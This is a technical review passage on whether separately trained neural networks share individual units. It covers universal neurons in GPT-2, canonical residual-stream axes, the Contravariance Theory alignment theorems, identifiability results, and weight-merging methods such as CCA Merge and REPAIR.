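Gurnee and colleagues matched MLP units across their GPT-2 models with five different seeds. They computed correlations over 100 million tokens of varied text, between every unit of one model and every unit of the other four, in any layer. They compared each unit's best correlation with a baseline, its best correlation after an approximate random rotation of each layer. The excess correlation is the difference between the two, averaged over the four other models:

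excess = average of (best correlation with a real unit − best correlation with a rotated coordinate)

Gurnee and colleagues called a unit universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5, and acknowledged that there is no principled way to choose the cutoff. In GPT2-medium, 1,253 of 98,304 units (about 1.3%) met this threshold. The share was about the same in Pythia-160M, a model from another family, but higher in GPT2-small, at 4.2%.

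The units that passed matched fairly consistently across models. On average, a unit's best correlation was only 0.105 higher in the most similar model than in the least similar one. Best partners also tended to be at similar depths. Universal units were usually inactive and occasionally very active, as one would expect of a detector for one specific thing, whereas other units' activations had a roughly bell-shaped distribution. Most universal units also had a clear interpretation. For example, some responded to a particular letter, and one responded when the previous token contained a comma. A unit that a researcher has managed to label is therefore probably more likely to have a counterpart than a randomly chosen unit.

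Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed the five GPT2-small models through training, using 5 million tokens. They calculated the share of universal units for each pair of models, then averaged the shares.

| Required excess correlation | After 25% of training | After 50% | After 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 9.6% | 11.0% | 11.3% |
| 0.5 | 4.7% | 5.6% | 5.7% |
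| 0.6 | 2.0% | 2.4% | 2.4% |

Raising the cutoff by 0.1 cuts the share of units counted as universal by half or more. The share grows over training, but modestly by comparison. More than 80% of the units that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. In the last two layers more than 90% were, while the middle layers changed more.

When Nandan and colleagues switched off the universal units, the models' predictions changed substantially, most of all in the first layer. Switching off "all non-universal neurons" had a minimal effect. Taken literally, this would mean that GPT-2 barely needs about 94% of its MLP units, which is hard to believe, so the control group may have been smaller than the wording suggests. Gurnee and colleagues also found that universal units tend to have large weights, and switching one off may matter more for that reason alone. A fair comparison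 would switch off equal numbers of universal and other units with weights of similar size.

### Coordinates of the residual stream

The residual stream is a harder case because no activation function acts on its coordinates one at a time. Many researchers have assumed that its axes are arbitrary. In November 2026, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues tested this assumption on 12 language models from six families, including Mamba, which is not a transformer (*Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*).

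They gave the models 627 sentences and averaged each model's activations over the tokens of each sentence. Using 60% of the sentences, they matched each unit in one model to the unit in the other with the highest absolute correlation, allowing several units to share the same match. They then measured the correlations on held-out test sentences. They repeated the procedure after ten random rotations and after a rotation optimised to maximise the score.

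With Pythia-160M as the reference, the average score was 0.27 for the original units and 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference was 0.021 (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.027), and the original units scored higher in all 12 pairs. Two Pythia-160M models with different seeds had the highest score, 0.30, but rotation lowered it by about as much as it did for the other pairs. Sharing an architecture therefore raised the overall similarity without noticeably increasing the advantage of the original units over rotated ones.

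Any set of axes would therefore reach most of the 0.27, and the original units add a small but very consistent amount. The optimised rotation did far better than the original units. de Varda and colleagues conclude that the axes are partially canonical, meaning neither arbitrary nor the best available.

Comparisons with brain scans from people reading the same sentences gave the same order. Across all the language-responsive voxels in one experiment, the scores were 0.037 for random rotations, 0.044 for the original units and 0.057 for the optimised rotation. In another experiment, they were 0.036, 0.047 and 0.067. In both, the original units scored about a third of the way from the random rotations to the optimised one. The scores are low partly because the scans were noisy. Even repeated measurements of the same voxel correlated at less than 0.06 on average.

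The axes also mattered for reading information out of a single model. De Varda and colleagues trained linear readouts for linguistic properties, such as whether a sentence was grammatical or how pleasant a word's meaning was. A few units had an unusually large share of the weight in the original coordinates, but the weight was spread more evenly after a random rotation.

The advantage of the original axes developed slowly. In Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, the average difference between original and rotated scores was 0.003 before training and 0.014 at the end. The largest increase came after about 60 billion tokens. Kapoor and colleagues had found that Procrustes alignment between Pythia models peaked much earlier, at around 8 to 10 billion tokens, and then levelled off or declined slightly. If both results hold, language models develop a similar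 overall geometry early in training and similar axes much later.

### Why the results seem to disagree

Some of these studies seem to find that networks share many units, and others that they share almost none. Much of the conflict comes from how they measure sharing. Li et al. and Gurnee et al. report the share of units above a cutoff, while Kapoor et al. report an average. For example, if 8% of a layer's units have a correlation of 0.7 with their partners and the rest have 0.25, the average is 0.29, which is close to the lowest layer score for the VGG networks. In the same layer, 8% of units are above 0.5, the same share as in Li et al.'s conv4.

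The cutoffs also differ. Li and colleagues required a raw correlation of 0.5, while the language-model studies required a correlation 0.5 higher than the rotated baseline. A unit with a correlation of 0.7 and a baseline of 0.25 passes the raw test but fails the stricter one. The two GPT-2 studies differ slightly from each other. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the excess over four models before applying the cutoff, so a unit with a good match in only one of them rarely passed. This may explain part of the difference between their 4.2% for GPT2-small and the 5.7% of Nandan and colleagues.

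Gurnee and colleagues cite Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), who found that networks with different initialisations "do not converge to a unique basis". Li and colleagues likewise concluded that networks share subspaces but not the specific units that span them. The rotation tests are compatible with these findings because they show only that some axes do better than others, not that two networks end up with the same axes. The residual-stream results fit both sets of findings, since the original units do better than random axes but far worse than the best ones.

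Architecture and where activations are recorded also matter. The largest effects of rotation come from convolutional networks. The theorem in *Contravariance Theory* linking shared axes to hard tasks relies on activation functions that act on each unit separately, and the residual stream has none. The null result for vision transformers may be compatible with the small effect in language models, because a difference of 0.02 is easy to miss in a few copies of one model. De Varda and colleagues could detect it because it appeared in all 12 pairs.

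Their matching rule may also have made the difference look smaller. As in the brightness example, semi-matching can match every unit to the rotated coordinate that best captures a shared signal. De Varda and colleagues describe such a signal in the late layers of the largest GPT-2 model, where all units follow one common direction with the same sign. When they matched by signed correlation instead, the advantage they had found for the original axes in one brain experiment became marginal.

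Layer width is a less convincing explanation. In Li and colleagues' networks, conv2 and conv5 both have 256 units, but 37% of units lack a partner in one layer and 75% in the other. Conv3 and conv4 also have equal widths but very different shares of units without a partner. Among the language models, GPT2-small and Pythia-160M have MLP layers of the same width, but their shares of universal units differ by a factor of three. None of these comparisons changes width alone, so width may still have some effect.

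The choice of inputs can change the result in several ways:

- **Averaging over tokens.** A unit that responds after a comma stands out when each token has its own row. In an average over a whole sentence, it mostly reflects how many commas the sentence has. The residual-stream study could have missed sharply tuned units for this reason.
- **Extreme tokens.** In most of their models, de Varda and colleagues found tokens at the start or end of a sentence with activations orders of magnitude larger than the rest. These tokens inflated the results until they excluded them.
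- **Number of inputs.** With about 376 sentences for choosing partners and 768 units to choose from, an unrelated unit can reach an absolute correlation of about 0.2 by chance. Held-out testing can't correct a wrongly chosen partner.
- **Unfamiliar images.** When Kapoor and colleagues tested their classifiers on 17 altered image sets, such as sketches and silhouettes, early layers stayed about as well aligned as before, but late layers diverged. They used Procrustes alignment for this test, so it doesn't show directly what happened to single units.

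Superposition could also produce a few excellent matches among many poor ones if networks represent their most prominent features with dedicated units and mix the rest across many units in ways that vary between runs. Liu and colleagues raise this possibility as a limit on their own theory, in which networks compress their features in unrelated ways. They note that animals of different species share some kinds of finely tuned cells, including cells that respond to faces. The bell-shaped activations of GPT-2's non-universal units would fit this explanation, because a sum of many unrelated features tends towards a bell curve.

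## Theoretical reasons for units to be shared

Separately trained networks line up unit by unit better than they would if their axes were arbitrary, though far from perfectly. *Contravariance Theory*, by Dan Yamins and Aran Nayebi, offers a mathematical explanation with three premises:

1. The activation function acts on each unit separately, so the directions along which the units lie affect what the network computes.
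2. A linear map relates the two networks, exactly or nearly, at neighbouring layers.
3. The task is hard enough to need many of a layer's units.

If all three conditions hold, many units in one network must have a counterpart in the other. The first holds in any layer with an ordinary activation function, but the other two are much less certain for real networks.

### How the activation function singles out the units

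Suppose two units of network A receive the values z₁ and z₂ and apply ReLU to each. Network B first rotates the same values by 45 degrees, so its units receive (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₂ − z₁)/√2. The rotation relates the two layers exactly before ReLU, but no linear map relates them afterward, even with an added constant.

| (z₁, z₂) | A after ReLU | B before ReLU | B after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | (3, 1) | (2.83, −1.41) | (2.83, 0) |
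| (2, 2) | (2, 2) | (2.83, 0) | (2.83, 0) |
| (1, 3) | (1, 3) | (2.83, 1.41) | (2.83, 1.41) |

A linear map plus a constant sends midpoints to midpoints. In A, the middle row is halfway between the other two. In B after ReLU, the halfway point would be (2.83, 0.71), but the middle row is (2.83, 0), so no such map can turn A's outputs into B's. The points (2, 1), (2, 0) and (2, −1) rule out a map from B's outputs to A's in the same way.

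A's outputs bend along the lines z₁ = 0 and z₂ = 0, where one of its units switches on. B's outputs bend along z₁ = −z₂ and z₁ = z₂. A linear map applied afterwards can stretch or tilt the outputs, but it can't move the bends. Reordering the units or multiplying them by positive numbers doesn't move them either.

The units of such a layer form a privileged basis, because the activation function treats their directions differently from all others. Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, tested whether this affects what networks learn. In an ordinary network, the activation function acts along the units, so if the learned representation aligns with them, it's hard to tell whether the units or the activation function caused it. To separate the two, Bird trained small autoencoders, which compress an image and then reconstruct it, using activation functions that act along other directions.

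To find where the activations clustered, Bird swept a narrow cone through activation space and measured the share of activations inside it. In one network with 24 units, tanh acted along 48 directions that mostly differed from the unit axes. The activations clustered around those directions only after training. Across the experiments, the activations did not align with the units when the activation function acted along other axes. The layer under study had no activation function immediately before it, so the clustering must have come from the learned weights.

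These experiments support the idea that the activation function affects which axes a network uses. But the networks were very small, and Bird examined each one alone. Two networks could both favour their unit axes and still put different features on them.

### From linear alignment to matching units

Yamins and Nayebi define two kinds of alignment between the networks. Both apply to a layer's values before the activation function, written zᴬ and zᴮ for the two networks.

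- **Weak alignment** means that one map of the form z → Tz + a turns zᴬ into zᴮ for every input in the task. T must be injective, meaning that it never sends two different vectors to the same place.
- **Strong alignment** means that every unit in A has its own partner in B. With ReLU, the partner's value is a fixed nonzero multiple of the unit's value. With softplus, log(1 + eᵗ), a smooth relative of ReLU, the two values have to be equal.

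Unlike a perfect correlation, strong alignment allows one unit to be a negative multiple of the other. It also differs in allowing no constant offset, because a ReLU unit switches on at zero. If a unit's values are normally distributed around zero, a partner with the opposite sign has a correlation of −1 with it before ReLU but only −0.47 after. A search for the partners the theorem predicts should therefore use absolute correlations before the activation function.

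The theorem covers only units that matter to the task. A ReLU unit counts as a used axis if its pre-activation is positive on some inputs and negative on others, and its outgoing weights are not all zero. A unit whose pre-activation is negative on every input contributes nothing, and one whose pre-activation is positive on every input acts as a linear function that the rest of the layer can absorb. Copies of a unit count once because they switch on at the same boundary.

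Let m be the smallest number of used units with which any network of the given architecture can reach a certain loss, and let d be the number of units in A's layer. The theorem states that if the networks are exactly weakly aligned at this layer and the next, and A reaches that loss, then

share of A's units with a partner in B ≥ m/d

With d = 512 and m = 300, at least 300/512, or 59%, of A's units have a partner. The true share can be higher, because every used unit has a partner. If A uses 450 units, the share is at least 88%, and the theorem gives no guarantee for the other 62 units.

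### Why the bends have to match

For ReLU, the proof follows a single bend from one network to the other:

1. Choose a used unit j in A and an input for which j is exactly at zero while no other unit is. As the input crosses this boundary, j switches on, and the slope of A's next layer jumps by an amount proportional to j's outgoing weights.
2. An injective linear map relates A's next layer to B's. Such a map can't turn a nonzero jump into zero, so B's next layer has a jump at the same inputs.
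3. B's next layer can jump only where one of B's own units crosses zero. Some unit i of B must therefore switch on along the same boundary as j.
4. Because of the weak alignment at the first layer, i's value is a linear function of A's values, plus a constant. So is j's. Two such functions that are zero in the same places must be multiples of each other.
5. Different used units in A have different boundaries, so no two of them share a partner.

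The 45-degree example fails at step 3. A linear map relates its two layers before ReLU, but the boundaries are in different places, so the next layers can't be weakly aligned if both networks use their units.

Softplus bends smoothly, so the proof uses curvature. Along a straight line through the layer's space, each unit contributes a smooth bump of curvature whose width and position depend on its weights. Two collections of bumps can have the same sum only if they contain the same bumps, apart from sign ambiguities that a further condition removes.

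### When the linear alignment is approximate

No two real networks are likely to be exactly weakly aligned, so Yamins and Nayebi also prove an approximate version. Let ω₁ and ω₂ be the root-mean-square errors of the linear maps at the two layers, and let ‖W‖ be the most that B's outgoing weights can stretch a vector. Then

share of A's units with a good partner ≥ m/d − (‖W‖ω₁ + ω₂)² / (κ²d)

A good partner is one whose score exceeds a threshold θ between 0 and 1. For ReLU units with mean zero, the score is 1 − √((1 − |r|)/2), where r is the correlation before the activation function. A threshold of 0.9 requires an absolute correlation of 0.98, and a threshold of 0.5 requires one of 0.5.

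The constant κ depends on the threshold and the set of networks considered, and the proof shows only that it is positive. If no positive constant worked, there would be a sequence of network pairs whose errors shrank to zero while some needed unit still lacked a good partner. Because the proof assumes bounded weights, some of these pairs would approach a limiting pair with exact weak alignment and a missing partner, contradicting the exact theorem.

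Without a value for κ, the formula can't give a percentage for any real network. For example, if d = 512, m = 300, ‖W‖ω₁ + ω₂ = 5 and κ = 0.5, at most (5/0.5)² = 100 of the needed units lack a good partner, so the guaranteed share is 200/512, or 39%. If κ is 0.25 instead, the limit rises to 400, which is more than the 300 needed units, so the formula guarantees nothing. Yamins and Nayebi leave calculating such constants for standard architectures to future work.

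### Zippering from the last layer backwards

So far, the argument assumes weak alignment at two neighbouring layers without explaining it. The zippering theorem requires weak alignment at only one late layer. If two minimal networks are weakly aligned at that layer, they must be strongly aligned at the layer before it. Strong alignment implies weak alignment, so the same argument applies to the layer before that, and so on towards the input.

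A network is minimal if every unit makes a contribution that the others in its layer can't reproduce. The theorem also has to exclude unusual cases in which different hidden layers produce identical outputs, such as a group of layers that does nothing overall. Yamins and Nayebi prove that, for minimal networks, these exceptions have probability zero if the weights are drawn from a smooth, spread-out distribution. However, trained weights come from an optimiser, and it is an open question whether training tends to lead towards the exceptions.

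In the approximate version, errors can grow at every step. Let e be the error at the late layer, and let L be the largest factor by which it can grow when the argument moves back one layer. After k steps, with the same L each time,

share of units with a good partner ≥ 1 − e²L²ᵏ / ((1 − θ)²d)

With L = 2, k = 5, θ = 0.9 and d = 512, the formula guarantees that 98% of the units are shared if the error is 0.01, but it gives no guarantee if the error is 0.1. Even a small mismatch at the output can therefore leave the early layers unconstrained, although the formula describes the worst case.

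The name comes from an observation by Thobani and colleagues, which *Contravariance Theory* describes. Linear maps between AlexNet-like networks trained from different seeds fitted well before each activation function, worse after it, and well again before the next. Yamins and Nayebi interpret the divergence as evidence that the networks use their nonlinearities. It also suggests that many units did not match, because if every unit had a partner that was a positive multiple of it, ReLU would preserve the match and the layers would still be linearly related after it.

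### Whether equal outputs imply linear alignment

Identifiability theory concerns how much of a model's internals its behaviour determines, given unlimited data. It can supply the weak alignment that zippering starts from. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) covers models that turn an input x into a list of M numbers, f(x), and each possible answer y into another such list, g(y). The probability of y is proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)), where the dot means the sum of the products of matching entries. GPT-2, GPT-3 and most image classifiers have this form, with f(x) as the last representation before the output.

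Suppose two such models, (f, g) and (f′, g′), assign the same probabilities to every answer for every input. For any two answers a and b, the ratio of their probabilities is the same in both models, and taking logarithms gives

(g(a) − g(b))·f(x) = (g′(a) − g′(b))·f′(x)

M pairs of answers give M such equations. If the differences between the answers' lists are linearly independent in each model, solving the equations gives f′(x) = Af(x) for a single invertible matrix A. Linear independence requires at least M + 1 possible answers. GPT-2 has enough, with about 50,000 tokens and far fewer dimensions. A classifier with ten classes meets the condition only if its last representation has nine dimensions or fewer.

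The result can't be strengthened from a linear map to a permutation for this whole class of models. For any invertible matrix A, replacing f by Af and g by A⁻ᵀg leaves every product f(x)·g(y), and so every probability, unchanged. Canonical correlations are also unchanged by such linear maps, and Roeder and colleagues use their average to measure how close trained models come to the predicted linear relation. They found that the fit improved with more data, larger networks and longer training.

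Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that two models can have almost equal outputs without having almost linearly related representations. In a simple two-dimensional example, one model places cats, dogs, cars and trucks at the north, east, south and west of a circle, so cats are opposite cars. Another model swaps dogs and cars, so cats are opposite dogs. A linear map keeps opposite directions opposite, so it can't turn one arrangement into the other. If the vectors g(y) are very long in both models, both are almost certain of the right answer for every input, so their probabilities are nearly identical.

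The proof of the exact result uses ratios between all the probabilities, including the tiny ones. Common measures of prediction error barely change when a model gives a wrong answer a probability of one in a million rather than one in a billion. Nielsen and colleagues found the same problem in CIFAR-10 classifiers, some of which performed similarly well but had very different representations. They propose a distance based on log-probabilities and prove that a small distance implies similar representations. In their synthetic experiments, wider networks were closer to each other by this measure and had more similar representations.

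Similar accuracy is therefore weak evidence that two networks' late layers are weakly aligned. A researcher who wants to apply the zippering theorem should measure that alignment directly.

### Spare units

Many networks have more units than their task needs. Theiss and colleagues catalogue changes to a network that preserve its function, and prove that these changes affect a hidden layer's activations only by adding, duplicating or rescaling features, or by reversing one of these steps.

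Some features are essential because their total contribution to the output isn't zero. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, every network these changes can produce keeps at least one unit at the boundary of each essential feature. The unit may be active on the opposite side of the boundary, which is the same sign ambiguity as in the weak–strong theorem. This supports the idea of shared units, but one-to-one matching can still fail when the networks have different numbers of copies.

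Added features cause more trouble because they can be almost anything. As the layer gets wider, the network can compute the same function with a wider range of similarities between the layer's responses to different inputs. Theiss and colleagues show that with ten inputs in general position and at least nine input dimensions, 44 extra units are enough to bring the correlation between this pattern of similarities and any chosen reference pattern arbitrarily close to 1 or −1. Such extreme cases are possible, but training may never produce them.

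They also challenge the principle behind *Contravariance Theory*, that harder tasks have fewer solutions. This is plausible for a network of fixed size, but developers use larger models for harder tasks, so the number of available solutions need not shrink.

Yamins and Nayebi respond to the worry that networks are oversized by pointing out that m should be compared with a layer's width, d, which is much smaller than the total number of weights. They expect m/d to be moderate or high in many trained networks, because larger language models keep reaching lower loss and so seem to use their extra capacity, though this evidence is indirect. They suggest measuring how many units a layer needs by pruning it, forcing its information through a bottleneck, or retraining the network with fewer units. The result also depends on the chosen loss, since a stricter target can only raise m.

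Only a small share of GPT-2's MLP units passed Gurnee and colleagues' test of universality, which gives some reason for doubt. If the theorem's conditions held closely and the models needed most of their units, far more should have passed. Either the models need few distinct units, or the linear alignment between seeds is too loose for the theorem to apply. The comparison isn't exact, because the main theorems cover ReLU and softplus while GPT-2 uses GELU, though the argument probably extends to GELU.

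Weight decay, a common training method that penalises large weights, may remove some of the spare features. Theiss and colleagues show that, among networks with the same function, those with the smallest sum of squared weights have no added features in their geometry, and under some further conditions they all have the same geometry. However, this doesn't guarantee a one-to-one match between units. Splitting a ReLU unit into two copies, and dividing the incoming and outgoing weights of each by √2, leaves the function, the sum of squared weights and the similarities between inputs unchanged. Two networks can therefore both have the smallest sum but different numbers of copies of the same unit.

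### Symmetric inputs

Even without spare units, a symmetry in the inputs can allow many equally good sets of units. Suppose the input is a compass direction, the task treats all directions alike, and each unit computes the ReLU of the cosine of the angle between the input and its preferred direction. The preferred directions of network A's four units are north, east, south and west, while those of network B's units are the four directions in between. The two sets are equally good, but A's north unit has a correlation of 0.59 with both B's north-east and north-west units, so it has no single counterpart.

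The weak–strong theorem doesn't rule this out. The two layers are linearly related before ReLU, but their bends are at different angles, so the next layers can't be exactly weakly aligned, though the networks can still do the task equally well.

In *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026) study this kind of freedom in general and show that input symmetries allow functionally equivalent representations, ranging from cleanly separated features to thoroughly mixed ones. A simple rotation doesn't always map one of these representations to another. Noise in gradient descent or a penalty on activity can produce sparse representations that keep drifting during training. They also found these effects in networks trained on images, where the symmetry was not explicit in the data. Procrustes alignment, like one-to-one matching, can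 miss that two such representations are equivalent.

### Transformers and the residual stream

A transformer has different kinds of coordinates, and the theory makes a different prediction for each about whether two networks should share them. Each block has an MLP branch and an attention branch, which moves information between tokens. Both branches add their outputs to the residual stream.

| Part of the transformer | What the theory says should match | Suitable comparison |
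|---|---|---|
| MLP hidden units | Single units | One-to-one matching |
| Attention heads | Whole heads | Matching by attention pattern and output |
| Residual stream | The space as a whole | Procrustes alignment or CCA |

The activation function acts on each MLP hidden unit separately, so the weak–strong theorem applies to these units almost unchanged. If the networks are weakly aligned at the branch's input and output, at least m/d of the hidden units are guaranteed to have partners.

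An attention branch contains several heads. Each head computes two lists of numbers for every token, a query and a key, and the dot products of queries and keys determine how much one token attends to another. The individual coordinates of these lists have no fixed meaning. If Q and K are the tables of queries and keys, multiplying Q by any invertible matrix R and K by the inverse transpose of R leaves the attention unchanged, because QRR⁻¹Kᵀ = QKᵀ. The values that a head passes on have a similar freedom.

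The attention pattern and the output of the whole head don't depend on these choices. Yamins and Nayebi prove that every used head has a matching head in the other network, under conditions that keep the heads distinct and prevent several heads from jointly reproducing one. If a task requires at least nine of a layer's twelve heads, at least 75% of the heads match.

They prove that no such guarantee is possible for the residual stream. In an idealised transformer, one can multiply the stream by any invertible matrix R, provided that every branch that writes to the stream applies R and every branch that reads from it applies R⁻¹. The outputs stay the same, but for almost every R, no coordinate of the new stream is a multiple of any coordinate of the old one. The two streams therefore have perfect weak alignment but no strong alignment.

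Real transformers have less freedom than this, because most of them normalise the residual stream before passing it to each branch. Dividing a vector by its length is compatible with rotating the stream, but not with stretching it more in some directions than in others. Procrustes alignment is therefore a natural first choice for the residual stream, and CCA is an alternative that allows more general linear maps. A poor one-to-one match in the residual stream is only weak evidence that the models have learned different things.

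Weak alignment can still propagate backwards through the residual stream. The proof removes the MLP branch first, then the attention branch, and repeats this for each earlier block. When a unit's partner has the opposite sign, subtracting one from the other leaves a term proportional to the unit's input, because ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) = t. In an ordinary layer this remainder is linear and harmless. After normalisation, however, it may be a nonlinear function of the stream, and Yamins and Nayebi construct two sublayers whose outputs are identical but whose inputs are not related by any linear map. The theorem must therefore assume that any such remainder is linear.

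This account fits Kapoor and colleagues' null result for vision transformers, which came from the residual stream. It also predicts that matching the MLP hidden units of the same networks would reveal shared axes.

The small but consistent advantage that De Varda and colleagues found for the original axes of the residual stream is compatible with the theorem, which shows only that a network's function doesn't force those axes to match. Training might still favour them. Bird lists initialisation, normalisation and the optimiser among the other possible sources of a privileged basis. Adam, a widely used optimiser, adjusts the step size for each weight separately, so it treats a rotated set of axes differently from the original.

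### Models recoverable up to a permutation

In some models, behaviour determines the representation almost unit by unit. *ICE-BeeM* (Khemakhem, Monti and colleagues, 2020) defines two grades of identifiability for models trained on the same data. Let f and f′ be the representations that two equivalent models learn.

- **Weak identifiability:** f(x) = Af′(x) + c, where A is a matrix and c a constant vector.
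- **Strong identifiability:** each coordinate of f equals one coordinate of f′, multiplied by a nonzero number and shifted by a constant. No two coordinates of f share a partner.

The model gives the probability of data x under a condition y, such as an image given its class, using the product of f(x) and g(y). It is weakly identifiable if the conditions vary enough. One way to make it strongly identifiable is to require that f take every value whose coordinates are all nonnegative, and no others.

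In two dimensions, if some inputs activate only the first feature and others only the second, the data reach both edges of the nonnegative quarter of the plane. Any rotation by less than 90 degrees then makes some values negative. If both features always stayed between 1 and 1.2, a small rotation would keep every value positive, so requiring nonnegative values would not fix the axes. Applying ReLU to the last layer makes the values nonnegative, but it doesn't ensure that they reach the edges of the region.

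Khemakhem and colleagues measure strong identifiability with the mean correlation coefficient, which is the average absolute correlation between coordinates paired by one-to-one matching. For weak identifiability, they first fit a linear map with CCA and then compute the same score. If CCA maps both representations into the shared space, each canonical direction correlates only with its partner, so the second score equals the average canonical correlation.

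They trained the model from 20 random initialisations on each of the image datasets MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and compared it with a version that ignored the conditioning variable y. The conditional model's representations were more consistent across runs by both scores. This supports the theory but does not isolate each of its conditions, because the two models differed in what they learned from as well as in their theoretical guarantees.

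The grade of identifiability a researcher needs depends on how they will use the representation. Weak identifiability may be enough for training a linear classifier, because the classifier can compensate for an invertible linear map. Khemakhem and colleagues give causal discovery as a case where it isn't enough. One causal discovery method tests whether an observed variable is independent of each recovered source of variation. A rotation mixes the sources, which removes the independence the method tests for.

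## Averaging the weights of two networks

Weight averaging is a practical way to compare the two methods. Researchers align network B to network A with each method, average the two sets of weights and measure how well the resulting network performs. An ensemble, which averages the outputs of two networks, is usually more accurate than either one, but both networks have to run on every input. A merged network takes no more computation to run than one of the originals.

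### Why unaligned weights don't average

The earlier networks A and B compute the same function with their two hidden units in opposite orders. Unit 1 computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂) in A and ReLU(x₁ − x₂) in B, so averaging its incoming weights gives ReLU(x₁). Unit 2 also becomes ReLU(x₁), and both outgoing weights average to 2.5. The merged network therefore computes 5·ReLU(x₁) and ignores x₂. On the input (0, 4), A and B both output 8, but the merged network outputs 0.

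Averaging fails just as badly with real networks. When Horoi and colleagues averaged pairs of separately trained VGG11 classifiers without aligning them, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 87.27% to 10.54%, about what random guessing among its ten classes would give.

The usual measure of this damage is the loss barrier. Let θᴬ and θᴮ hold all the weights of the two networks, and let L be the loss. Then

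barrier = max over λ of [ L(λθᴬ + (1 − λ)θᴮ) − λL(θᴬ) − (1 − λ)L(θᴮ) ], with λ between 0 and 1

Two networks are linearly mode connected if the barrier is close to zero, so that every weighted average of them works about as well as the originals. Entezari and colleagues conjectured that, for wide enough networks, some reordering of one network's units nearly always removes the barrier. Jordan and colleagues set out to explain why this conjecture seemed to fail in deep networks.

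### Applying a map and undoing it

Let Tᵢ be the map that aligns layer i of B with layer i of A. Horoi and colleagues merge the weights W and biases b of each layer as follows:

Wᵢ = ½ (Wᵢᴬ + Tᵢ Wᵢᴮ Tᵢ₋₁⁻¹), bᵢ = ½ (bᵢᴬ + Tᵢ bᵢᴮ)

Tᵢ maps the outputs of B's layer i into A's coordinates. The next layer of B was trained on the old coordinates, so we multiply its weights by Tᵢ⁻¹ to undo the map. The networks' inputs and outputs already correspond, so they need no map. If T swaps the two hidden units of the small network B, B becomes an exact copy of A, and averaging the two also gives A.

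The activation function comes between applying the map and undoing it. A permutation commutes with ReLU, so B still computes the same function, but a general linear map doesn't. In the two-unit CCA example, the map from B to A predicted a₁ as 0.6b₁ + 0.2b₂ and a₂ as 0.2b₁ + 0.6b₂. Suppose B's units receive the values (2, −4):

1. Without the map, ReLU gives (2, 0), which goes to the next layer.
2. With the map, the values become (0.4, −2) before ReLU and (0.4, 0) after it.
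3. Undoing the map gives (0.75, −0.25), so the next layer of B gets the wrong input, including a negative value that ReLU could never produce.

CCA therefore has to align the networks well enough to outweigh the damage it does to one of them. Horoi and colleagues limit this damage by leaving A unchanged and transforming B into A's coordinates. Averaging in CCA's shared space would be riskier, because a shared coordinate can carry information in its negative values, which ReLU would erase.

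Uriot and Izzo (2020), in *Safe Crossover of Neural Networks Through Neuron Alignment*, had already used CCA without damaging either network. They worked on neuroevolution, which improves networks by mutating them and combining pairs of "parents". They used the weights in the canonical directions to match units, then reordered whole units accordingly and averaged the parents. They compared this with matching by ordinary correlation in fully connected networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10. Aligned parents produced offspring with a lower validation loss than either parent. The CCA matching was sensitive to the number of principal components kept, but not to the strength of ridge regularisation.

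### CCA Merge against permutations

CCA Merge, a 2024 method by Horoi and colleagues, applies the full linear map instead. They compared it with Li and colleagues' correlation matching and with Ainsworth and colleagues' weight matching, which chooses the permutation that brings the two sets of weights closest together. The networks started from different random weights and were trained on the data in different orders. The table gives average test accuracy over four merges of two networks, or three for ImageNet. A label such as ×8 means every layer has eight times the standard number of channels.

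| | VGG11 ×1, CIFAR-10 | ResNet20 ×8, CIFAR-100 | ResNet18 ×4, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original networks | 87.27% | 78.77% | 75.44% |
| Ensemble | 89.65% | 80.98% | 77.62% |
| No alignment | 10.54% | 14.00% | 0.12% |
| Correlation matching | 54.39% | 72.90% | 51.45% |
| Weight matching | 55.40% | 74.29% | 45.41% |
| CCA Merge | 82.65% | 75.06% | 63.61% |

CCA Merge scored higher in all three comparisons, by 27 points on VGG11 and 12 on ImageNet, but by less than one point on the wide ResNet20.

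Horoi and colleagues attribute the result to the limits of one-to-one pairing. In ResNet20 ×8 networks, correlation matching paired 25–50% of A's units with a unit other than their most correlated one, so the average for those units leaves out the better match. The highest correlations were well short of 1, and each unit tended to have several fairly good partners. In CCA's map, a unit's most correlated partner nearly always had one of the five largest coefficients for that unit.

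These statistics show that the permutation leaves information unused, but they don't show that this causes the loss in accuracy. They come from the ResNet20 ×8, the network in the table where CCA Merge gained least. The largest gain, on VGG11, had a different main cause.

### Collapsed variance

Averaging two imperfectly matched units weakens their activity. If both have variance σ² and their correlation is r, the average has variance σ²(1 + r)/2. Jordan and colleagues report a typical correlation of 0.4, which leaves 70% of the variance. The calculation is exact only for the first layer, but if each of ten layers lost the same share, less than 3% would remain. In merged VGG and ResNet50 networks, they measured a more than tenfold fall in variance by the last layers. The late units of a 35-layer network barely responded to the input.

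The REPAIR correction rescales and shifts each merged unit so that its mean and standard deviation equal the averages of those in the two original networks. Adding it to correlation matching cut the barrier between ResNet50 networks on ImageNet from 76% to 20%. Networks with batch normalisation, which already standardises each unit using stored statistics, mainly need those statistics recomputed after merging.

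Horoi and colleagues' ResNet results include this step, but the VGG11 results in the table above don't, because standard VGG networks have no normalisation layers. In an appendix, they repeated the VGG11 merges with REPAIR:

| | ×1, uncorrected | ×1, with REPAIR | ×8, uncorrected | ×8, with REPAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alignment | 10.54% | 29.89% | 10.45% | 73.75% |
| Correlation matching | 54.39% | 84.56% | 62.58% | 88.35% |
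| Weight matching | 55.40% | 85.62% | 73.74% | 88.94% |
| CCA Merge | 82.65% | 85.02% | 84.36% | 88.17% |

With the correction, CCA Merge's lead over correlation matching shrinks from 28 points to half a point at the standard width, and weight matching does best at every width tested. Most of the information evidently survived a one-to-one merge but was too weak for later layers to use. CCA Merge probably needed less correction because a mixture of B's units tends to correlate more strongly with a unit of A than any single one of them does, so averaging removes less variance.

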